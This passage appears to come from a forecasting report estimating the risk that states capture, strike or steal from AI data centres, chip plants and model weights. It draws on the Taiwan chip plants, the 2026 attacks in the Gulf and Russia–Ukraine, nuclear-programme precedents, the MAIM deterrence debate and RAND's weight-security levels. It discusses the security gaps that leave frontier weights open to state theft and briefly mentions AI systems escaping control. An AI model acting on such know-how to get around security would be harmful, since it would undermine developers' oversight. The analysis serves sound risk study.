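Russia could not easily replace the outside water and power that the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant depended on. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied the plant's cooling water. Wells could provide enough for reactors that had shut down, but not for all six at full power. The plant also repeatedly lost all outside electricity, and in autumn 2025 it relied on diesel generators for about a month.

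Capturing the plant still deprived Ukraine of a major source of power, and it gave Russia a position that Ukrainian forces could not safely shell and something to bargain with. The plant later came up in peace talks. A captured data centre could have the same uses, so an army might stay even if it could not get the data centre working.

Russia's main aim was to take Ukraine, or at least its south, and the nuclear plant lay in its army's path. A data centre near a front line would probably suffer similar damage to its power supply and cooling, but its owner could move much of the work to another site within hours or days, which Ukraine could not do with a reactor. Capturing a data centre is therefore a less effective way to hurt its owner than capturing a reactor, unless the owner has no spare capacity elsewhere.

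### Do Taiwan's chip plants attract an invasion?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its leading plants are in Taiwan. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. A Chinese invasion is therefore the most discussed way an army might capture part of the AI supply chain.

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000 for the argument that Taiwan's chip plants deter an invasion. China buys large numbers of Taiwanese chips, and a war would stop the supply. The United States and its allies also need the plants, so they have a stronger reason to defend the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output.

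Export controls weaken the first part of this argument. If China can't buy the best chips, it loses less when the plants stop. It might even gain in relative terms, because American AI developers depend on TSMC much more than Chinese ones do. The second part weakens as TSMC builds plants abroad. Its first factory in Arizona began producing advanced chips in late 2024, and in March 2025 the company raised its planned American investment to $165 billion.

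Others argue that the plants make Taiwan an attractive target. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state-backed think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Her remark shows that the idea has circulated in Beijing, but not that the leadership shares it. In 2021 two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants if China invaded, so that China could not expect to benefit from them.

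The timing suggests that chips are not the main cause of the dispute over Taiwan. The Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949, and its forces shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. Oil discoveries since the Second World War seem to have increased conflict only in areas that more than one state could plausibly claim, and chips may work similarly. They could still affect when China acts or how hard the United States fights.

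### Could the plants run under occupation?

In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He said an invasion would leave the plants unable to operate because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had an interest in discouraging an attack, but the technical facts support his claim.

The most advanced plants print circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable these machines remotely. Even if the machines were left running, they would need regular servicing and spare parts. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, which have a limited shelf life. In 2019 one bad batch spoiled so many silicon wafers that TSMC expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

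Taiwan also imports nearly all its energy, and its stocks of natural gas last less than two weeks. A blockade or damage to the ports could stop the plants before any soldier reached them.

Brooks's argument about dispersed production, described earlier, therefore applies very strongly here. China has many chip engineers and its own plants for older chips, so it could probably restart some of Taiwan's simpler production lines after a year or two. The most advanced lines would be much harder to restart. China would immediately gain any finished chips in the warehouses, and perhaps machines and engineers for its own industry, as the Soviet Union did from Germany.

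Even so, Chinese troops who held a silent plant in Tainan for a month would meet the threshold for armed capture.

### Forecasts of an invasion

Many discussions of the threat to Taiwan mention 2027. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Pacific, told senators that the threat could become real within six years. In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon said that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

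These statements concern what China may be able to do. As for its intentions, American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025*, published in February 2025, 65% of the strategists and other experts surveyed agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who agreed and can't be read as a probability, because all of them might agree if each thought the chance was 55%. The question could also cover a blockade or the seizure of a small island.

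The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a survey of American and Taiwanese experts in January 2024. About a quarter of the Americans and a sixth of the Taiwanese thought China was then able to carry out an invasion of Taiwan. Large majorities thought it could impose a quarantine, using coastguard and police vessels to control the island's trade.

Altman's findings point to a smaller target than Taiwan's main island. Taiwan also holds Pratas, an island in the South China Sea more than 400 km away, with a small garrison and no permanent civilian population. China could seize it and bet that nobody would start a large war to get it back. That would add another case to Altman's list, but China would not gain any chip plants.

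The five attempts to conquer whole countries since 1945 give a rough yearly rate for a full invasion. If Taiwan accounts for a sixth of the worldwide risk, its share is about 1% a year. The sixth is a guess that puts Taiwan's risk far above an average country's. A reasonable range is 0.5% to 3% a year, or about 2% to 14% over five years. Reading the Atlantic Council's majority as a 50% chance within ten years would give nearly 7% a year, but part of that would cover blockades and small islands.

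### A rate for armed capture

A state might go to war mainly to capture compute. Altman's 175 attempts average 1.6 a year. If one in ten were mainly for material gain, and one in a hundred of those were aimed at compute, the rate would be about 0.16% a year. This is probably too high, because the states that hold compute tend to be strong or have strong allies. A central estimate of 0.05% a year seems more reasonable.

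Capture as a by-product of war is much more likely. Even a failed invasion of Taiwan could lead to it, because TSMC's main plants are near the west coast, facing China, and a landing force might hold one without reaching the capital. But the landing could also fail immediately. A one in three chance that an invading force would hold a plant for 30 days gives a central rate of 0.33% a year.

Armies could also overrun data centres elsewhere. Altman's list is too narrow to estimate how often, because it leaves out occupations by armies that did not want to keep the territory, such as the United States in Iraq in 2003. A rough count gives about 20 invasions since 1945 in which foreign troops held a substantial area for at least a month, or 0.25 a year. Most were in countries that would have had no large AI data centre even if the technology had existed. If one in a hundred such invasions reached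 a site of 10 MW or more, the rate would be 0.25% a year. The low and high figures in the table assume one in 500 and one in 25.

| How the capture happens | Low, per year | Central, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war fought mainly for compute | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| An invasion of Taiwan for other reasons | 0.1% | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| Another war that reaches a data centre | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
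| Any of these | 0.16% | 0.63% | 2.7% |
| Chance within five years | 0.8% | 3.1% | 13% |

Taiwan accounts for about half of the central estimate, and wars fought mainly for compute account for less than a tenth. News that China had assembled an invasion fleet should therefore change the forecast far more than news that AI chips had become more valuable. The forecast should also rise if large data centres spread to exposed countries, because an army could capture a site near a possible front line without having planned to.

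## Attacks meant to destroy or deter

A rival state might be able to damage a data centre in Tennessee, though its army could hardly hold one. A raid in March 1945 is a precedent for destroying an asset to keep it from another state. About 600 American bombers wrecked a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin. Germany was close to defeat and had no prospect of an atomic bomb, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted the plant destroyed because it lay in the zone that Soviet troops were about to occupy.

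### Choosing between a strike and a capture

Suppose a rival state gains D by denying a data centre to its owner, and a further U if it can use the site itself. A strike costs the attacker S, while capturing and holding the site costs K. The strike is worth D − S and the capture D + U − K, so the attacker prefers the strike when

K − S > U.

Fear of what the owner might do with the site doesn't affect the choice between strike and capture, because D is no longer in the formula. It does affect whether to attack at all, since a strike is worthwhile only if D > S. By the earlier estimate, a year-old 1 GW site is worth $25 billion to $33 billion. Holding one in the United States or China would almost certainly cost an invader more than that. Growing fear of a rival's AI should therefore raise the rate of strikes much more than that of captures.

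In Clancy and Naugle's model, states compete by adding to their own chips, electricity and skilled workers and by damaging their rival's. A state that can't buy the best chips may find it easier to slow its rival than to catch up.

A state can also gain some control over a data centre by threatening to strike it unless the owner admits inspectors, stops a training run or shares a model. There is no known case of a state doing this to an AI developer. In Altman's count of territorial threats, only two succeeded after 1944, which suggests that such demands usually fail.

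### The Gulf strikes of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases, and its drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Some reported strikes on data centres during the war are much better supported by evidence than others.

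| Date in 2026 | Reported event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates | Amazon confirmed it |
| 1 or 2 March | A drone damages an Amazon site in Bahrain by striking nearby | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| 11 March | A missile hits a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran | A press report, which suggests that American or Israeli forces fired it |
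| About 23 March | Drone activity disrupts Amazon's Bahrain services again | Amazon confirmed the disruption but not direct damage |
| 1 April | A drone hits an Amazon site in Bahrain | A press report; Amazon later said it lost a second group of sites there in April |
| 2 April | Iran attacks an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iranian claim |
| 21 July | Cruise missiles destroy Amazon's Bahrain site | Iranian claim, which nobody could verify at the time |

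Accounts of the first attacks differ on the timing. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War* (2026) puts the strikes on the Emirates before dawn on 1 March. But 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes an Amazon notice that puts the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates. Someone may have mistaken the Pacific time for local time. The Stack reports that the Bahrain site went offline on Monday 2 March, but some accounts date all three strikes to Sunday.

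Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, so that one accident should not stop the whole region. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage. Banks, payment services and delivery apps had outages.

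Early reports understated how long repairs would take. Two days after the first strikes, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that the disruption was localised and limited and that recovery in the Emirates was progressing. By the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that most customers had already moved elsewhere, and that Amazon would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

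The July missile claim adds little to this. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported that the whole Bahrain region had been unavailable since a second zone failed in April. Even if the missiles hit, the service had already been down for about three months, though the strike may have ruined what Amazon still hoped to repair.

None of these reports says that any of the sites trained frontier models. The sites mostly provided ordinary cloud services to banks, companies and governments. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* noted that Bahrain's government had moved about 85% of its data to Amazon's local region. The strikes show that a state will attack large commercial data centres in wartime, but they are weak evidence about attacks on frontier training sites.

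### What Iran wanted

Iran may have struck the Bahrain data center because of its military role, but this is unproven. Iran's Fars News Agency said the strike was deliberate and concerned the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon declined to comment on the claim. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude, but researchers cited by NDTV found that American rules keep government and military data in the United States or on military bases unless officials give special permission. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that the Gulf sites might have held some contractors' data, but not classified work.

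The NDTV essay suggests a simpler explanation, that Iran hit the data centres because they were within reach. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and those that got through also struck airports and hotels. The evidence fits this explanation better than an attempt to weaken American AI, since Iran gained no obvious advantage in AI by disrupting Gulf banks. If Iran did hit whatever it could reach, the risk to a site depends mainly on how close it is to a war, whereas a campaign against American AI would put the most advanced sites in the greatest danger.

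Iran's threats soon went beyond Amazon. On 31 March its state media named 12 American companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

Iran's threats may have affected AI more than the damage did. Iran had explicitly threatened the planned 5 GW campus in the Emirates, and by September the Emirati government was reportedly reviewing the plan. OpenAI was to take a fifth of the capacity but had still not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. OpenAI had announced its involvement in May 2025, so some of the delay came before the war. Iran may have discouraged a large AI project,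 but it gained no control over how anyone used the chips.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. An attack on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in Kyiv. Russia's defence ministry said it wanted to disrupt the Ukrainian armed forces' communications, but Ukrainian authorities found no sign of damage to military systems, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пошуки альтернативної "перемоги"* (2026). Russia had also destroyed a government backup data centre in Kyiv with a missile in February 2022, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026). Claims that Iran was the first state to attack a data centre can therefore be true only of commercial sites.

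Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 18 October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to the internet company Yandex, one that Sberbank was building, and one belonging to the social media company VK. Yandex's sites held three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will find hard to replace. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* put the electrical capacity of Yandex's Kaluga site at 63 MW, about a twentieth of what Colossus 2's computing equipment can draw. The gap in computing power is much wider, because A100s are several years older than the chips at Colossus 2 and do far less computation per megawatt. These strikes are the closest known case to an attack on a country's AI development, but a Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russian AI was as much as three to five years behind the leaders.

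The exchange suggests that mutual vulnerability may not protect data centres. A pro-war Russian blogger wrote that both sides had treated them as an informal red line until Russia crossed it. Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) cites a former head of Yandex Ukraine as saying that about 80% of Russia's data centres were in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Russia struck first even though it probably had more to lose. But the two countries had already been at war for more than four years, so Russia risked much less by escalating than China or the United States would by starting a war.

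Good backups reduce what an attacker gains. After Russia destroyed the Kyiv data centre used by the hosting company MiroHost, only about one in 20 of its customers had problems, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. A network analyst quoted in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls 2026 the first year in which destructive drone strikes on data centres became commonplace.

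### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Wartime strikes on cloud services are weak evidence about whether a state would attack an AI project to stop it. Nuclear programmes, which other states have sometimes tried to destroy, are a better comparison because they are also expensive technical projects that could shift the balance of power.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Using statistical models that controlled for other likely influences, they found three features that made this more likely: a recent violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and very different foreign policy interests. They concluded that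 states attack mainly when a particular enemy's bomb seems especially threatening.

Counting plans as well as attacks is useful because it includes cases where a state considered attacking but didn't. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, but neither country attacked it.

The table lists the main physical attacks on nuclear programmes up to 2026, including those since the study ended. It treats the wartime Allies as one attacker.

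| Programme | Attacker | Years | Were the two already fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Allies | 1942–45 | Yes |
| Iraq | Iran | 1980 | Yes |
| Iraq | Israel | 1981 | No |
| Iran | Iraq | 1984–88 | Yes |
| Iraq | United States | 1991, 1993, 1998 | Yes, in 1991 |
| Israel | Iraq | 1991 | Yes |
| Syria | Israel | 2007 | No |
| Iran | Israel | 2025 | No |
| Iran | United States | 2025, and reportedly 2026 | No, in 2025 |

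In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States bombed three of the main sites. President Trump said the raid had "obliterated" them, but an early American intelligence assessment estimated that it had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. In July 2026, during the wider war, Iran accused the United States of attacking a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. According to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), Iran presented its missile attack on Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain as retaliation for the alleged attack at Darkhovin.

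An attack can also make the target try harder. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 study *Revisiting Osirak* concluded that Israel's destruction of Iraq's reactor in 1981 pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons programme. Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

### A rate per programme and per hostile pair

About 30 countries have at least seriously explored building nuclear weapons, according to the usual scholarly counts. Enemies attacked the programmes of five of them (Germany, Iraq, Iran, Israel and Syria), or 17%. If the average programme lasted 15 years before it succeeded or ended, the 30 programmes total about 450 programme-years, which gives an attack rate of 1.1% a year, or 5.4% over five years.

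The risk to a particular programme depends on how many enemies it has. If each programme had two hostile states able to strike it, there were about 60 hostile pairs and 900 pair-years. The table lists nine attacker-target pairs.

| Attacks counted | Pairs | Chance per pair, per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Only pairs not already fighting | 4 | 0.44% | 2.2% |

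The figure of two enemies per programme is a guess, and assuming one instead would double both rates. The average also doesn't show a strong regional pattern. Every pair since 1945 was in the Middle East or involved the United States attacking a Middle Eastern country. Sweden and Switzerland once explored nuclear weapons, but nobody bombed them. Fuhrmann and Kreps's results help explain why, since neither country had recently fought an enemy that feared its nuclear programme.

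### Why a state might attack early

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. For example, a state might have a 50% chance of winning a war over some prize today, but only a 10% chance once its rival has superintelligence. If its losses from fighting would equal 25% of the prize, attacking now is worth 50% minus 25%, or 25% of the prize. If it waits and bargains, it can expect to get roughly 10%, in line with its chance of winning by then. It therefore does better to attack, unless its rival can credibly promise not to use the advantage.

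If the state thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival will succeed, waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50, or 38% of the prize. The state should then wait. The break-even point is a 62.5% chance of success, and it would be higher if an attack would only delay the project.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that could lead states to fight over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND research on the subject, emphasised what leaders believe about AI. It concluded that telling leaders how much powerful AI could change the world may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

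A state that underestimates AI is less likely to strike, even if its rival is about to succeed. A state that believes exaggerated claims might strike unnecessarily. Forecasters should track what officials in Beijing and Washington say privately and what they fund, as well as what the models can do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur) took a more hopeful view of these threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers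 don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

Rivals would want to stop such a project whether they feared its success or a loss of control, and the three authors think sabotage is much easier than building superintelligence or protecting the project. If every government understands this, none has much reason to start one. The authors believe this deterrence already exists among the great powers and should be strengthened.

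MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack and so depends on weapons that can survive one. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival has used force. That threat depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so any improvement in the defence of data centres weakens it.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival may not recognise when an AI project is about to become dangerous. Unlike a nuclear test, a breakthrough in an algorithm may leave no trace outside the building, and a large data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial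 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers the related question of whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply to critics that the trigger could be a stage before superintelligence, when AI systems do nearly all the research on their successors. This stage would require a lot of computing and change how a whole company works. Spies would have a good chance of noticing, since private laboratories are poorly protected against them. The reply is fairly convincing for a project that takes months, but much less so if the decisive stage takes only a few weeks.

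Another objection is that computing is too dispersed for sabotage to work. In autumn 2026, the five largest sites had only 28% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks. The developer could also keep copies of its weights elsewhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors' argument doesn't depend on permanent damage, because a delay gives governments time to negotiate and a rival can threaten to attack again. They also want governments to keep track of advanced chips, which would make a hidden reserve harder to build. But repeatedly attacking dozens of sites would be war, which would make the threat harder to believe.

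The most serious problem is escalation. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and either might treat an attack on its territory as the start of a general war. To reduce this risk, the proposal calls for a ladder of responses that both sides understand in advance, starting with covert sabotage and leaving open force until last. It also calls for data centres to be far from cities, to limit deaths. The two governments would have to agree on what each step meant, and they have not done so. A covert operation might also look like preparation for something worse.

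*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also rather make the United States better able to withstand a rival's advances than try to restrict them. A state can improve its own resilience without its rival's agreement, which is an advantage over MAIM. But resilience does nothing to stop a rival from building a system that escapes control, one of the dangers MAIM tries to address.

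### What the nuclear cases can tell us about AI

The nuclear record probably overstates the risk of an open attack on a leading AI developer. The United States and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only one of the targets in the table, Israel in 1991, had nuclear weapons. Iraq's missiles did no serious damage there, and Iraq was already under heavy bombardment. An attacker also gains less by destroying a data centre if the weights and the researchers survive.

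The historical record could understate the risk if leaders come to believe that superintelligence would neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons let a weaker country deter a stronger one, so a state could tolerate a rival's bomb by building its own. Aschenbrenner and others expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive lead. A government that agreed would have more reason to attack than the United States had in 1964, when it decided to accept a Chinese bomb.

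Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors are mixed for the United States and China. The two countries have very different foreign policy interests, but they last fought each other directly more than 70 years ago, in Korea. China's autocratic government makes its AI programme the more likely target, but the United States leads in AI, so China has more reason to fear falling permanently behind.

### The chance of a strike by the end of 2031

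This forecast counts armed strikes on any kind of data centre, so another one within five years is very likely. Ukraine or Russia could carry one out as early as January. Even a one-in-three chance each year would mean an 87% chance over five years, and a one-in-two chance would mean 97%.

The answer is less certain for AI data centres of at least 10 MW. Using the earlier prior of one event in ten years and the record from 2021 to 2026, the five-year chance of a strike is 25% if none of those six years had a strike and 45% if one did. Which figure applies depends on whether Yandex's Kaluga site counts as "mainly" for AI, since two of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit also ran ordinary cloud services.

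For a frontier training site in the United States or China, the nuclear cases give a starting rate of 0.44% a year in each direction, or about 0.9% in total. Dividing by four because both countries have nuclear weapons lowers the total to 0.22%. The possibility of a war over Taiwan adds about 0.1 percentage points, based on the earlier central rate of 1% a year for such a war and a one in ten chance that it would include strikes on these sites.

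| Case | Strike outside an existing war, per year | Strike during a war over Taiwan, per year | Chance of either within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Central | 0.22% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| High | 0.9% | 0.6% | 7% |

The low case divides the nuclear rate by 20 instead of four. The high case uses the full rate, which might be right if leaders became convinced that a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. It also assumes that one in five wars over Taiwan would include such strikes. These figures exclude hacking and other covert sabotage, which a nuclear-armed rival would probably try first.

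## Theft of model weights by intelligence services

A state that would not risk bombing a rival's data centre may still try to copy the model weights stored there. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, whereas a developer that hands over weights under a legal order knows about the order.

Theft is also cheaper than seizure, because a state must pay every day to hold a captured site but has to steal the weights only once. The standard study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND, points out that intelligence services build tools for use in many operations, so one more theft costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

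A state can deny a theft more easily than an invasion, since the traces of a theft may fit several countries or a criminal gang, while soldiers in a control room leave little doubt about who sent them. Even a government that knows who stole the weights may keep quiet, because publishing its evidence could expose its own spies.

Outsiders learn that a state has stolen model weights only if somebody notices the copying, links it to the state and makes it public. If each step has a 60% chance, outsiders would learn of about 22% of such thefts. Developers also have reasons to stay silent, since news of a theft could alarm customers and investors. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The company told its staff that April, but the public found out only when the press reported it in July 2024. OpenAI thought the hacker was a private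 individual with no link to a foreign government.

### No public case so far

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one clear leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Somebody put Meta's LLaMA online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with researchers. A model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in January 2024, and Mistral blamed a customer's employee. The public learned of these leaks because the leakers published the files, but an intelligence service would want to keep its copy secret.

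A security failure at Anthropic in 2026 shows how easily a developer can miss unauthorised use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside companies gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They had access for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

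Chinese developers were still behind in early 2026, which is only weak evidence against a secret theft of American weights. Stolen weights might have let them catch up, but an intelligence service could keep a stolen model for its own hacking or analysis and never give it to a company.

Most targets of weight theft are American. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. American agencies therefore have less reason to steal Chinese weights, unless China is keeping better models secret.

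### The Linwei Ding case

In the best-known theft of AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The theft did not involve model weights. Ding began copying the files to a personal account in May 2022, and he secretly worked with technology companies in China while he was taking them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

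A conviction for economic espionage under American law requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. The verdict therefore does not show that Chinese intelligence ran the operation, and this forecast does not count the case as weight theft.

Google discovered Ding's copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2024. Ding had by then publicly presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up, which made him easier to catch than a professional spy would have been.

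### Copying a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. This gives a company a model that behaves like the original in the areas the company asked about, but not the original weights. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about competitors doing it without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these, or 1%, to DeepSeek. OpenAI made its own accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek again in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*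 (2026) states that one of the distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

In September 2025, when *Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, the company's researchers had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI by saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which may have contained text generated by other companies' AI. Chinese officials have dismissed American accusations of AI theft as groundless. Some critics in the United States called Anthropic hypocritical because it had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. That criticism of Anthropic's conduct is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the accusations are true.

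Outsiders can't easily check the accusations because the developers hold the account records. The developers also benefit commercially if the US government restricts their Chinese competitors. But Anthropic gave specific numbers and named the companies, which makes its claims more credible than a general complaint.

RAND counts distillation as a way to steal a model because it treats imitation as a kind of theft. This forecast does not count it, so anyone who uses RAND's estimates has to allow for the difference. Distillation is also easier to detect than weight theft, because an imitator has to send questions to the developer's servers, where they leave a record, while someone who copies the weights may leave little trace. The many known cases of distillation therefore don't show that it is more common than weight theft. Distillation may also reduce the demand for stolen weights, though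 the imitation still lacks the original model's full abilities.

### What the strongest attackers could do

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers. It sorted attackers into five classes and, for each class, defined a security level (SL) that should stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
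|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can each run more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

The experts also rated 38 kinds of attack. In an example from RAND's summary of the study (2024), an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a certain kind of software weakness, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance.

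Each rating covers a single step against an ordinary technology company with only basic protection, so an 80% rating does not mean an 80% chance of stealing the weights. If a theft took three independent steps with an 80% chance each, it would succeed 51% of the time. The chance would be lower against better security and higher for a state that could try again or use another route.

RAND thought that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. It described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. It also warned that its estimates might understate the threat, because many of the government experts said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

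The experts disagreed most about these operations. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about employee access to the weights. Some wanted to limit it to no more than a few dozen people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND assumed a foreign attacker, and expected developers to have a much harder time defending against their own country's intelligence services if those services were willing to operate against them at home. China's developers would be in that position, but most have already published their weights.

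### Where developers stand in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with security assessments, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither company was "even fully" at SL3, well below what it would need against China.

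Anthropic similarly acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this is stronger evidence than the anonymous sources. In December Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required companies and governments to work together.

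An independent estimate is slightly more favourable. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4.

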